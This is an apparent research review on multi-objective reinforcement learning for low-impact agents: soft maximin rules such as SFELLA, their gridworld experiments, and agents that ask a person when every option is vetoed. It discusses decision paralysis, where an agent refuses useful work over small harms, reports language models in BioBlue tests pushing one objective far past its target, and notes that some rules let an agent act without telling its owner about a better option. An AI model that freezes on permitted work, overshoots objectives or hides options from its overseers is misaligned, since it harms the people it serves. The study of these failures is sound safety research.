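The earlier route, with a one in ten thousand chance of breaking a vase worth 10 points, shows the difference in risk aversion. SFELLA leaves the route's Q-value of −0.001 almost unchanged, so the robot takes the risk for even a tiny benefit. If the robot transforms the reward instead, breaking the vase scores about −22,000, and a one in ten thousand chance of that lowers the route's expected value by about 2.2. A single reward for the tea would have to exceed about 8 to make the route worthwhile.

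Transforming rewards also changes how the agent treats damage it repairs. In the Doors task, the agent loses a safety point when it opens a door and regains it when it closes the door, so the two cancel in the Q-value. SFELLA turns the separate rewards into −1.72 and +0.69, a net loss of about 1. An agent trained on transformed rewards would therefore have a reason to avoid the door.

But transforming rewards can also be less cautious than transforming Q-values. Suppose the robot loses 0.3 on the carpet at each of ten steps. Applying SFELLA to each reward and adding the results gives −3.5, while applying it to the Q-value of −3 gives −19.1. An agent that transforms each reward can therefore do a lot of damage for a small total penalty by doing a little at a time.

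The transform can also be applied to the total from each complete episode before averaging over episodes. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) recommends this order when people care about the balance between objectives within each episode. The table shows SFELLA applied to the three cases in all three ways, with the Q-value taken at the start of the episode.

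| Case | Each reward | Q-value | Total of each episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 10 | −2.2 | −0.001 | −2.2 |
| Losing 1, then regaining it | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Losing 0.3 ten times | −3.5 | −19.1 | −19.1 |

Transforming the episode's total seems to handle all three sensibly. It counts the small risk of a large loss, lets repairs offset damage, and adds up a long series of small losses. However, training an agent this way is harder. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a weighted sum turns the problem into an ordinary one with a single objective, whereas non-linear functions complicate the algorithms but can describe more accurately what people want.

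*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that, for the standard risk-averse functions, including the exponential kind to which ELA belongs, no reward that depends only on the current step can add up to the concave function of the original total. Such a reward would have led to the same behaviour while avoiding the complications.

The agent therefore needs a record of the rewards it has already received. In an example from the 2026 paper on augmented states, an agent first receives either (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, and then chooses between the same two rewards. If it received (4, 0), it should choose (0, 4) to finish with a balanced total of (4, 4). Without a record of the first reward, it has no way to determine which choice would balance the total. Including past rewards in the agent's description of its current state solves this problem, but the agent must then keep receiving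 reward signals after deployment.

For this reason, Smith and colleagues included past rewards when their agents had to balance several resources. They left past rewards out of the low-impact tasks, where including them brought no improvement.

*AETDICE* (2026), which presents a recent training method, uses a concave function with a built-in limit for a simulated walking robot. The robot fell over when its training optimised efficiency alone. Adding the term

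ln(safety total − 80% of the highest possible safety total)

prevented this. Each time the margin above the 80% limit shrinks to a tenth of its size, the term falls by another 2.3, and it falls without limit as the margin approaches zero. The designer gets a curve instead of a sudden cut-off but must again choose where the limit lies.

### Soft maximin within a priority order

The researcher who compared rewards with Q-values also proposed using soft maximin within the two priority groups described earlier, where safety objectives come before performance objectives. Within each group, the agent would transform the scores and add them up. The researcher compared the safety group to the constraints in constraint programming, a method for finding solutions that satisfy fixed conditions, but the agent could still trade safety objectives against one another in a risk-averse way.

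Soft maximin would combine the safety group's scores into the single number that a threshold needs. For the robot's safety group, the vase and the papers, SFELLA gives −20.8 for running, −8.1 for walking, −6.4 for the study route and 0 for standing still. With a threshold of −7, only the study route and standing still pass, and the study route is then chosen for its higher task score. SFELLA on its own would keep the robot still, because it shrinks the 6 points for delivery to 1.9, which cannot outweigh the study route's penalty of 6.4. In the hybrid, any task gain is enough for an action that passes the threshold to beat standing still.

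The same threshold of −7 allows one loss of about 2.1 or 66 losses of 0.1. With 66 losses, SFELLA on its own would need a task gain of about 1,000 to act, while the hybrid agent would act for any gain. With 67, the hybrid agent would not act however large the gain. Adding objectives can therefore still stop it from acting unless the designer loosens the threshold, which would allow a larger loss on any single objective.

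## Experiments with soft maximin agents

Smith and colleagues tested their functions in three experiments, which they published online in 2022. SFELLA, their function with a logarithm for gains, did best overall, mainly because agents using it made fewer mistakes while learning. No task had more than three objectives, so we can't tell from the results whether an agent with dozens of objectives would act.

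### Four gridworlds

The first experiment used BreakableBottles, UnbreakableBottles, Sokoban and Doors, where each agent has one task score and one safety score. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then ran for another 100 without learning. Smith and colleagues repeated this 100 times for every agent and judged the agents on the hidden score, which includes penalties for broken bottles, cornered boxes and open doors.

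| Task and phase | SFELLA | TLO-A | Plain sum | SEBA | ELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles, during learning | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 | 1.43 | 4.08 |
| BreakableBottles, after | 36.00 | 36.00 | 27.42 | 25.90 | not given |
| UnbreakableBottles, during learning | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 | 28.71 | 16.35 |
| UnbreakableBottles, after | 43.64 | 43.63 | 43.70 | 43.70 | not given |
| Doors, during learning | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 | −0.48 | −9.33 |
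| Doors, after | 43.00 | 43.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 | not given |
| Sokoban, during learning | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 | −14.98 | 5.28 |
| Sokoban, after | 4.36 | 40.00 | −4.00 | −4.00 | not given |

The scores during learning are much lower because they average over all 5,000 episodes, including the early ones, when the agents act largely at random.

After training, SFELLA matched TLO-A in every task except Sokoban. The Doors task shows how SFELLA improves on a plain sum. Leaving the doors open saves two moves, worth 2 points on the task, but loses 1 point on safety, so an agent that adds the scores leaves them open. Under SFELLA, the lost safety point lowers the combined score by 1.72, while raising the task total from 43 to 45 adds only about 0.04, so the agent closes the doors.

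SFELLA's clearest lead over TLO-A, 4.73 points per episode, came during learning in BreakableBottles, where TLO-A sometimes stalls while holding two bottles. SFELLA always gives the task some weight, so it keeps moving. Breaking a bottle carries a 50-point penalty, so the lead is equivalent to one broken bottle every ten or eleven episodes, although part of it comes from the time TLO-A loses by stalling. Smith and colleagues argue that such mistakes matter when an agent has to learn in the real world. In Doors and UnbreakableBottles, SFELLA led TLO-A by less than 1 point.

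In Sokoban, SFELLA usually pushed the box into the corner, which scores −4, while TLO-A always found the reversible solution, which scores 40. SFELLA's average of 4.36 is consistent with 19 reversible solutions in 100 runs. SFELLA reached 40 when Smith and colleagues multiplied the safety rewards by 10 or 100, or divided the task rewards by 100, so the failure depends on the relative size of the two rewards. They suggest that getting safety right before pursuing the task, as a priority order does, may be especially important in Sokoban.

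ELA beat SFELLA in Sokoban during learning but did far worse in Doors and UnbreakableBottles. A likely reason is that ELA's curve is almost flat at a task score of 40, so a few wasted moves make practically no difference to the agent.

### Why SEBA did no better than a plain sum

SEBA, which squares the safety losses, scored almost the same as the plain sum in all four tasks. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the agent earning positive safety rewards for repairs, such as closing a door, when SEBA allows only zero or negative safety scores.

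This can't be the whole explanation, because SEBA scored only 25.90 after training in BreakableBottles, where nothing can repair a broken bottle and so the safety reward is never positive. The small size of the losses seems at least as important, because SEBA is stricter than a plain sum only for losses above 1. For example, the expected loss of 0.27 from carrying two bottles counts as only about 0.07. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the safety rewards by 10, SEBA found the best solution in BreakableBottles, Doors and Sokoban, even though repairs still earned positive rewards.

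### Larger and smaller rewards

Smith and colleagues predicted that a smooth curve would work better than TLO-A when the size of the safety rewards changed, because a threshold suits only one scale. They repeated the experiment with either the task rewards or the safety rewards multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100.

Rescaling the safety rewards gave 16 combinations of task and scale. In the paper's table, SFELLA scored significantly better than TLO-A during learning in six of these and significantly worse in two, though the text gives five wins. The paper first describes the support for its prediction as mixed, but later describes the results as contrary to the prediction. The plain sum beat TLO-A in seven of the 16 combinations and lost in one, so an agent doesn't need a loss-averse curve to do well on this test.

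In Doors, SFELLA did have the expected advantage. With safety rewards a tenth of their original size, it still closed the doors and scored 43 after training, while TLO-A left them open and scored 25. Presumably TLO-A's threshold suited the original penalty, and the smaller penalty met it even with the doors open. When the safety rewards were a hundredth of their original size, SFELLA left the doors open too.

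SFELLA did worse in BreakableBottles. With safety rewards scaled down to a hundredth of their original size, its final score was 7.01, compared with 17.32 for TLO-A and 26.38 for the plain sum. When Smith and colleagues instead multiplied the safety rewards by 100, SFELLA averaged −3.49 during learning, while the plain sum averaged 6.05. With rewards that large, the expected loss from carrying two bottles is 27, which SFELLA's exponential turns into a penalty of about 500 billion. No realistic task reward can outweigh that, so the soft rule behaves like a strict priority for safety.

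SFELLA did better when Smith and colleagues rescaled the task rewards. It beat TLO-A in ten of the 16 combinations and lost in five, three of them in Sokoban. SFELLA's logarithm helps because making the task rewards 100 times larger adds at most about 4.6 to their value.

SFELLA was designed for scores that mostly lie between −3 and 3, but task scores in these gridworlds approach 50. Its designers suggest rescaling each objective so that its scores are on average 1 point away from zero, but they did not test this.

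### The curve applied to rewards

In these tests, the agents applied the curve to Q-values. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, also applied it to each reward as it arrived. SFELLA then lost its lead over TLO-A in BreakableBottles and did much worse than TLO-A in Doors. It kept an advantage in UnbreakableBottles under some conditions.

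In Doors, the agent leaves the doors open because SFELLA, when applied to each reward separately, magnifies time penalties as much as safety penalties. It turns the 1-point penalty for each time step into 1.72, so saving two steps is worth 3.44, while leaving the doors open loses only 1.72 on safety. When SFELLA is applied to Q-values instead, it shrinks the value of saving those two steps because they are part of a large positive total.

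When a single reward follows an action, both methods arrive at the same values after enough training and differ only in how fast the agent learns about gains and losses. Smith and colleagues expected this to hold generally, but it doesn't for a sequence of rewards, such as the robot's ten small losses on the carpet.

### Rounded scores

The second experiment in the journal paper tested whether SFELLA learns well because its curve is smooth. Smith and colleagues rounded the Q-values for one objective at a time to the nearest multiple of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 or 100, then applied the curve. They expected larger steps to make SFELLA more like TLO-A, since a threshold is a kind of step.

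The table gives SFELLA's average hidden score during learning.

| Rounding | BreakableBottles | UnbreakableBottles | Doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety to the nearest 0.01 | 6.61 | 27.94 | 4.02 |
| Safety to the nearest 1 | 4.08 | 28.77 | 4.64 |
| Safety to the nearest 100 | 1.39 | 28.72 | −1.02 |
| Task to the nearest 0.01 | 6.47 | 27.91 | 3.96 |
| Task to the nearest 1 | 6.37 | 27.79 | 3.80 |
| Task to the nearest 100 | −40.38 | −8.23 | −39.01 |
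| TLO-A, without rounding | 1.82 | 27.10 | 3.96 |

The score collapses in the last SFELLA row because rounding to the nearest 100 turns any task score below 50 into zero, so the agent sees no benefit in finishing. Rounding the safety score this coarsely hides every harm, and in BreakableBottles the agent then scores about the same as one that uses a plain sum. Even with steps of 1, an expected loss of 0.27 rounds to zero, which helps to explain the fall from 6.61 to 4.08. In UnbreakableBottles, rounding the safety score improved the results slightly, because the agent can pick up a dropped bottle and gains little from extra caution.

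Smith and colleagues conclude that SFELLA does well because it responds to changes in both scores across their whole range. The experiment supports this for SFELLA but is weaker evidence about thresholds. Even with safety rounded to whole points, SFELLA scored more than twice as high as TLO-A in BreakableBottles. Rounding alone therefore doesn't reproduce TLO-A's stall, which also requires a rule that makes the agent ignore the task until it has met the safety threshold.

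The position of the steps matters too. Smith and colleagues changed only the size of SFELLA's steps and always placed them at multiples of that size, whereas TLO-A's single step was tuned to the tasks. They suspect that a rounded SFELLA would regain its performance if they also tuned the position of its steps. The Sokoban results add little, because SFELLA already performed badly there with the finest rounding, scoring about −18.

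### Food, drink and gold

The third experiment compared SFELLA with MORE, which makes the same choices as ELA. The agent's world has a food tile, a drink tile and an empty tile between them, and the task never ends. Each step on the food tile adds 0.1 food and takes away 0.09 drink. Each step on the drink tile adds 0.02 drink and takes away 0.018 food. Each step on the empty tile takes away 0.001 of both. To keep both scores from falling, the agent has to spend about five times as long drinking as eating.

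Smith and colleagues ran each agent 100 times for 20,000 steps and measured the last 5,000 steps of each run. An agent that maximised a plain sum settled on one resource to avoid the penalty for moving between them. MORE and SFELLA both balanced the two resources, spending about 56% of their time on the drink tile and 11% on the food tile. SFELLA collected slightly more food, equivalent to about four extra steps on the food tile.

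Smith and colleagues then added a gold tile. Each step on it yields 0.1 gold but drains 0.018 food and 0.09 drink, and the agent never loses gold it has collected. They expected SFELLA to collect more gold than MORE, but at 0.1 gold per step it didn't, and each agent spent only about 4 of its last 5,000 steps on the gold tile. SFELLA wasted fewer steps crossing the empty tile (27.6%, against 29.5% for MORE). They think MORE crosses more often because it tries to keep the scores balanced at every moment.

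The agents diverged when gold became more valuable. Smith and colleagues repeatedly doubled its value, from 0.1 to 1.6, with 10 runs at each value. They report that SFELLA spent 258.4 of the last 5,000 steps on the gold tile and MORE spent 40.0. They don't say which gold value these counts are for, but it is almost certainly 1.6, because 258.4 × 1.6 is 413.4, the amount of gold they give for that value. They describe 413.4 as SFELLA's lead over MORE. If both step counts are totals, however, 413.4 is all the gold SFELLA collected, and its lead was about 349.

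MORE's visits to the gold tile peaked when gold was worth between 0.2 and 0.4, then fell as gold's value rose further. The shape of the curve explains why. We can see this by comparing how much a third visit adds under each function when an agent already has the gold from two.

| Value of gold | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third visit under MORE | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
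| Third visit under SFELLA | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Under MORE, two visits to a rich gold tile bring the agent close to the most gold can add, so it has little reason to return. Under SFELLA, the value of a third visit keeps rising but never exceeds about 0.41. This fits the results, in which SFELLA's visits hardly changed between 0.8 and 1.6. Smith and colleagues speculate that the number of visits might fall at still higher values, but the logarithm by itself predicts only that it would level off.

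At the highest gold value, SFELLA gained close to 100 points of gold per 1,000 steps and lost about 2 points of food and drink, which Smith and colleagues regard as a small sacrifice. In a task that never ends, though, the total loss keeps growing. The agents' record of past rewards fades by 1% per step, so a loss of 0.002 at every step never appears as a deficit of more than about 0.2. If food were a bodily need with a limited reserve, the agent could run out of it while its record showed only a small deficit.

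### What two or three objectives can show

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that SFELLA can handle many objectives, and they describe balancing three as a start. Their worlds have only a handful of tiles, and the agent can visit every situation many times during training. They argue for using SFELLA with more objectives because it spares the designer from setting many thresholds, but this doesn't prevent it from stalling when many small losses add up.

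The tasks also differ from the low-impact set-up because the agent always loses points by waiting, and adding objectives wouldn't change that. None of the three experiments has the design needed to test whether an agent does nothing when it has many objectives. Such a test would give the agent a harmless option to wait and a large number of penalised objectives, and would count how often it waits as the designer adds more objectives.

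All the published tests of SFELLA described here come from the team that invented it, and no independent replication appears to have been published.

### Later benchmarks

One member of that team has since built tasks with more scores. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes eight main gridworld benchmarks on themes from biology and economics. Several involve homeostasis, or keeping a quantity within a healthy range, so the agent loses points for eating too much as well as too little. The benchmark with food, drink and gold has seven scores, one for gold and three each for food and drink (consumption, deficiency and excess). Another benchmark adds silver and requires the agent to collect both metals. The agent is tested on different layouts from those it trained on, which makes it harder to succeed by memorising a room.

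The suite's seven scores aren't all independent, since an agent can't be both too hungry and too full. The suite is still closer to the many-objective case than the 2022 tasks are. Pihlakas also proposes increasing the weight on a safety objective exponentially as the agent moves further from the target, which is the idea behind SFELLA's treatment of losses.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) turned similar themes into text-only tasks for language models. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, on four tasks with at most two main objectives. Each model did each task 10 times, choosing an action at each of 100 steps. It saw its past actions and a separate reward for each objective. No rule combined these rewards for the models, so the tasks tested whether they would balance the objectives on their own.

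Both models largely succeeded at keeping a single quantity near its target, but when they had two to manage, both sometimes drove one of them far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed well for 41 steps and then kept adding to the second quantity, which ended 227 points too high. In another, almost every time it acted on that quantity, it added 5 units more than the time before, and the quantity ended nearly 11,000 points above its target. In a single step near the end of that run, it gained 325 points for consumption and received a penalty of about 110,000.

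Another task offered diminishing returns, much like SFELLA's logarithm. The model divided 10 units between two objectives at each step and lost points if the totals became unequal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all 10 units to the first objective from step 11 onwards and ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. It lost about 21,400 points for imbalance over those 90 steps. An explicit hint to balance the objectives improved performance but didn't prevent such failures.

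Pihlakas and Kuriakose report selected examples but no overall failure rates, and the models completed some runs without trouble. The results therefore show that these failures can happen, but not how often, and they may not apply to newer models. They also do not directly test soft maximin, because neither model was built to maximise a concave function of its scores.

The failures are nearly the reverse of decision paralysis. When a quantity was too high, the best action was often to add nothing and let random changes bring it down. Both models could wait like this when managing one quantity, but had difficulty when managing two.

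Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the models copy their own recent actions and that the models' training added rewards together in a way that favours pursuing one objective and neglecting the rest. They propose training language models with concave functions instead. *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* makes the same proposal for reinforcement learning and for fine-tuning language models, with target ranges for some objectives and diminishing returns for the others.

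## Asking a person when every option is vetoed

An agent that finds no acceptable action could tell a person so instead of silently doing nothing. In an online essay, Smith and colleagues suggest that decision paralysis "might be a feature rather than a bug", because it sometimes marks a good moment to ask for human feedback. The answers could also help people tune the agent's goals. The soft maximin experiments don't test this idea, because none of them gave the agent anyone to ask.

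### When the agent asks

Smith and colleagues propose a test in which the agent ranks its options twice, once with its cautious rule and once with a plain sum of the scores. The agent asks a person for help if the cautious rule vetoes the plan that the sum ranks first and no other usable plan remains. If both rules rank the same option first, it doesn't ask, even if that option is to do nothing.

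Suppose the robot in the hall uses the soft maximin function SFELLA as its cautious rule. The table shows whether the robot asks a person, both with the original scores and in two variations.

| Situation | Plain sum chooses | SFELLA chooses | Does the robot ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original scores | running | standing still | yes |
| A new route scores 3 on delivery and disturbs nothing | running | the new route | no |
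| The owner is less thirsty, so every delivery scores 6 points less | standing still | standing still | no |

The new route gives the robot a usable plan, so it doesn't need to ask. When the owner is less thirsty, even running has a total of −1, and the tea isn't worth the damage under either rule.

The robot would also do better to describe all its options than to ask only for permission to run. The sum favours running, but the owner might prefer the study route, which spares the vase. If the owner refused permission to run, the robot would have to ask again.

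With many objectives, the test can fail to detect paralysis. Suppose an action gains 5 points on the task and loses 0.1 on each of n penalised objectives, and the only alternative is doing nothing. With up to 17 penalised objectives, an agent using SFELLA acts without asking. With 18 to 49, SFELLA vetoes the action but the plain sum is still positive, so the agent asks a person. With more than 50, the sum is negative too, so the agent does nothing, without asking. That may be right if the losses are real, but a person might have pointed out that most of them were trivial.

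Both rankings also assume that the scores are comparable. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that agents built on multi-objective optimisation cannot recognise incommensurable options, those that cannot be ranked on a common scale. If the cat's sleep and the owner's papers are incommensurable, the two rules may still agree on a route, and the robot will take it without asking. Wang also considers human oversight an insufficient remedy in many settings.

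### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Smith and colleagues cite an earlier design in which an agent also asks someone else for help. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that is unsure how the world works. The agent has many world models, each of which predicts its observations and rewards after any series of actions. It uses Bayes' rule to update its confidence in each model as evidence comes in.

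To choose an action, the agent collects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It finds each policy's lowest expected reward across those models, then follows the policy for which this value is highest. A higher β adds less probable models, which makes the agent more pessimistic. The following invented example uses rewards between 0 and 1.

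| World model | Probability | Reward on the usual route | Reward on a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

With β at 0.8, the agent considers models A and B and takes the shortcut, which earns at least 0.7. With β at 0.95, it also considers model C, in which the shortcut earns nothing, so it takes the usual route. With β at 0.99, it also considers model D, and the worst-case reward is zero on both routes.

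In that last case, the agent lets a mentor choose the action. The mentor may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. This is the closest counterpart to decision paralysis in Cohen and Hutter's design, but the agent asks for help instead of doing nothing.

The agent may also defer when the mentor seems likely to do much better. At each step, it picks one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the mentor's expected reward. It defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random positive margin. Suppose the mentor's expected reward is 0.9, the agent's worst case is 0.5, and the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The agent then defers with probability 0.2.

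Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can surpass its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better reward more than half the time.

Their safety theorem covers events that have never happened before. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any given one, even if its designers cannot describe it. The proof uses a copy of the true world model that makes the same predictions until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence from before the event can distinguish the two models, so the agent can't rule the copy out. If β is high enough to include the copy, causing the event has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent does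 something else or defers.

The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the agent never causes the event first:

probability ≥ 1 − (1 − β) ÷ (c × w)

Here w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world model, and c is the copy's initial probability divided by w. For example, if w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, β must be 0.9999999 for the bound to reach 99%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make the early decisions, because the evidence from those decisions can raise w considerably.

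The theorems need strong assumptions. The agent's models must include the true world and the mentor's true policy, and real rewards must stay above some small positive number. For the safety theorem, the models must also include every world up to some level of computational complexity, and detecting the event must be simple enough to fit within that level. The mentor can still cause the event, so people have to trust the mentor not to cause it. The results on reward and deferral hold only in the limit, so a designer can't use them to predict how many requests to expect in the first year. The full calculation is also intractable unless the set of models is very simple.

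The agent in this design has a single reward and considers the worst case across its models of the world, not across objectives. If all its models agreed that bringing the tea would break the vase, it would do whatever that reward favoured. Smith and colleagues' agent has conflicting objectives, so it might ask for help even if it knew exactly what would happen. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that Smith and colleagues' agent would be safe, or that it would ask less over time.

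The person's job also differs, because Cohen and Hutter's mentor takes over the decision, whereas Smith and colleagues want a person to clarify what the agent should do. Cohen and Hutter point out that people supervising an agent may not recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves.

### Would the agent ask about everything?

In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri (2022) argue that a method for avoiding side effects must sometimes allow a large impact, for instance if people need one AI system to protect them from another. In the comments, Ben Smith suggested that a paralysed agent could report which side effect was stopping it. If the supervisor accepted the side effect, they could rewrite the task to include it.

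Another commenter liked the idea but objected that almost every decision has conflicting outcomes, because doing one thing means not doing another, so the agent would refer nearly every decision to people. They thought the idea was promising only for a system that decides a few things, and asked whether people could understand the plans of a very advanced AI. Smith agreed that this was harder than he had first imagined.

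Whether a missed opportunity counts as a harm depends on the zero point. If each score is relative to doing nothing, the robot doesn't lose tidiness points by bringing tea when it could have been tidying. But the objection holds even without missed opportunities, since a long list of objectives produces enough small harms by itself.

Smith replied that the agent could learn from people's answers. It would predict how a person would resolve each conflict, and act without asking when its confidence was high enough. People could still correct its mistakes.

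The commenter answered that this confidence level would be hard to set, because the agent's confidence in any one action depends on how many options it has. For example, if a person would be equally happy with any of 20 routes, the agent might give each a 5% probability and ask the person to choose, even though any route would be fine. The agent could avoid this by predicting separately whether the person would object to each route. It would still need a cut-off, and if it acted whenever it was 95% sure the person would approve, it could be wrong up to one time in twenty.

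Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, and each plan has a 1% chance of harming each objective, independently of the others. The agent uses leximin, so it acts without asking only if it finds a harmless plan. The harms are small enough that acting always has a higher plain sum than doing nothing, so the agent asks a person whenever every plan harms at least one objective. With n objectives and k plans per decision, the expected number of questions per day is 1,000 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)ᵏ.

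| Number of objectives | Questions per day with one plan | Questions per day with ten plans |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96 | almost 0 |
| 50 | 395 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 634 | 10 |
| 200 | 866 | 237 |
| 500 | 993 | 936 |

If each question takes a minute, one person can answer 480 in an eight-hour day. The agent asks more than that once it has about 65 objectives with one plan per decision, or about 264 with ten. As before, correlated harms would reduce the number of questions. If the agent also learned to predict nine answers in ten, the 936 questions in the last row would fall to about 94.

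Researchers have studied whether an agent can safely ask for help less and less often. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studies an agent that tries to maximise its probability of avoiding catastrophe over all its steps together. This is demanding, because a 99.9% chance at each step leaves only about a 37% chance over 1,000 steps. The paper also aims for the agent to almost stop asking eventually. But according to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), Plaut and colleagues have proved that an agent must keep asking at a steady rate or risk catastrophe. An agent that asks less over time therefore seems to need extra assumptions, such as Cohen and Hutter's assumption that its models include the truth.

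Several agents may also compete for one person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that can search for missing information or ask a person for it. Asking early can save time, because the agent can do other work while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer, but asking later may spare the person an interruption. When an agent has finished all its other work, the best policy uses two thresholds for the number of failed searches to decide whether it should search again or ask. A paralysed agent has less to gain from searching, because it may already know the facts and lack only permission.

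### How well current agents ask

Recent benchmarks test whether agents built on language models ask about missing information, which is an easier matter to settle than a conflict between values. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores both the share of an agent's questions that are relevant (precision) and the share of gaps in the task that its questions address (recall). It combines them as

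Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps. An agent that asks 50 questions, five of which are relevant and cover all the gaps, has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, so it scores about 0.18. If it asks five questions, and four of them are relevant and cover four of the gaps, it scores 0.8. No model tested on the benchmark was consistently good at both precision and recall.

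*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On information-finding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions asked across all the models, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement.

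The answers were not always helpful either. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of answers added details missing from the task, but 9% contradicted the task. Agents scored 0.14 on average in cases with a contradictory answer and 0.29 in the others. Agents tend to ask more on harder tasks, so simply comparing cases with and without questions would be misleading. In comparisons within the same task, asking was associated with better results for four models and worse results for five.

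In both benchmarks a program plays the person, so the results don't show how well real people would answer. They might get tired or approve plans without reading them, especially if they had hundreds to review each day.

Requests for permission are closer to what Smith and colleagues propose. When simulated users wanted to review an action first, the agents in *PersonaCUABench* asked in 78% of cases, mostly for confirmation, compared with 16% when users told them to go ahead. These agents were largely following instructions, whereas a paralysed agent would have to recognise for itself that it needed a person's approval.

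## What each rule risks

Any rule that lets an agent act when every option harms something must allow some harm. To compare the rules, suppose an agent has a task, 20 side objectives to protect, and four options to choose from. The scores are invented.

| Option | Task | Side objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 on all 20 |
| A | 3 | 0 on all 20 |
| B | 12 | −0.05 on each of the 20 |
| C | 1,000 | −4 on one, 0 on the other 19 |

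The next table shows how the rules value these options. In each subtraction, the first number comes from the task and the second from the losses. The last column gives the choice when A isn't available, which is the more likely situation for an agent with many objectives.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice | Choice without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 3 | 12 − 1 = 11 | 1,000 − 4 = 996 | C | C |
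| SEBA | 3 | 12 − 0.05 = 11.95 | 1,000 − 16 = 984 | C | C |
| LELA | 3.95 | 13 − 2.03 = 10.97 | 1,001 − 57.6 = 943.4 | C | C |
| SFELLA | 1.386 | 2.565 − 1.025 = 1.540 | 6.91 − 53.60 = −46.69 | B | B |
| ELA | 0.950 | 1 − 1.025 = −0.025 | 1 − 53.60 = −52.60 | A | nothing |
| Maximin | 0 | −0.05 | −4 | nothing or A | nothing |
| Leximin | 0, then a gain of 3 | −0.05 | −4 | A | nothing |

Whether C is a good choice depends on what the loss of 4 represents. If it is a broken window, the agents that refuse C give up a large gain to avoid minor damage. If it is somebody's death, the agents that choose C are dangerous. Option B is easier to judge, because its losses total only 1 point against a gain of 12. If A is unavailable, maximin, leximin and ELA all give up that gain.

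Weighting the total harm doesn't lead the agent to choose B. It chooses C if the weight is below about 249 and A if the weight is higher. A threshold does better here. With a limit of 1 point of total harm, the agent chooses B, and it switches to C only when the limit reaches 4.

Whether an agent asks a person before acting depends on its rule and the available options. Under the test that Smith and colleagues propose, an agent using ELA or leximin would ask about C if A weren't available. An agent using SFELLA would carry out B without asking, and an agent using leximin would carry out A without asking if A were available. In these last two cases, the owner might never learn that an option worth 1,000 points existed.

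### The scale of a loss

Suppose the loss of 4 is £400 of damage, recorded in hundreds of pounds. If the designer records it in thousands instead, the same damage scores −0.4. SFELLA's penalty falls from 53.6 to 0.49, so C's value rises to 6.42 and the agent chooses it over B.

A plain sum also depends on units, but a tenfold change of unit changes its penalty only tenfold, while SFELLA's penalty changed by a factor of about 109. A smaller error would also have led SFELLA to rank C above B, since it does so whenever the recorded loss is below about 1.85.

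The opposite error, overstating losses, can bring back paralysis. If the designer records each of B's losses as 0.058 instead of 0.05, an agent using SFELLA already prefers A. If A is unavailable, the agent does nothing once each recorded loss exceeds about 0.12.

Maximin and leximin avoid such errors when they compare an action with inaction, because changing the units doesn't turn a loss into a gain. But they treat a trivial loss the same as a grave one.

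Smith and colleagues suggest a calibration, which they did not test, that multiplies each objective's scores by a constant so that their average distance from zero is 1. This is similar to dividing by a standard deviation, but it uses distance from zero instead of from the mean. Zero stays where it was, so losses remain negative and gains positive. They suggest that an agent could learn the constants and adjust them as it sees more scores.

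Calibration would remove the error in the example, because damage recorded in hundreds or thousands of pounds would end up with the same score. But it could also remove real differences in severity. Suppose a penalised objective scores zero except in a fraction p of cases, when it loses L points. Its average distance from zero is pL, so the rescaled loss is

L ÷ (pL) = 1/p

After rescaling, the score no longer reflects the size of the loss. If the agent scratches a table in 5% of cases and breaks somebody's leg in another 5%, both harms score −20, and SFELLA turns each into a penalty of about 485 million.

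An agent that keeps readjusting its scales might also end up doing nothing as it becomes safer. If it cuts a harm's frequency from 5% to 1%, the rescaled loss grows from 20 to 100. If it stops causing the harm altogether, the average distance from zero eventually becomes zero, and the formula no longer gives a scale.

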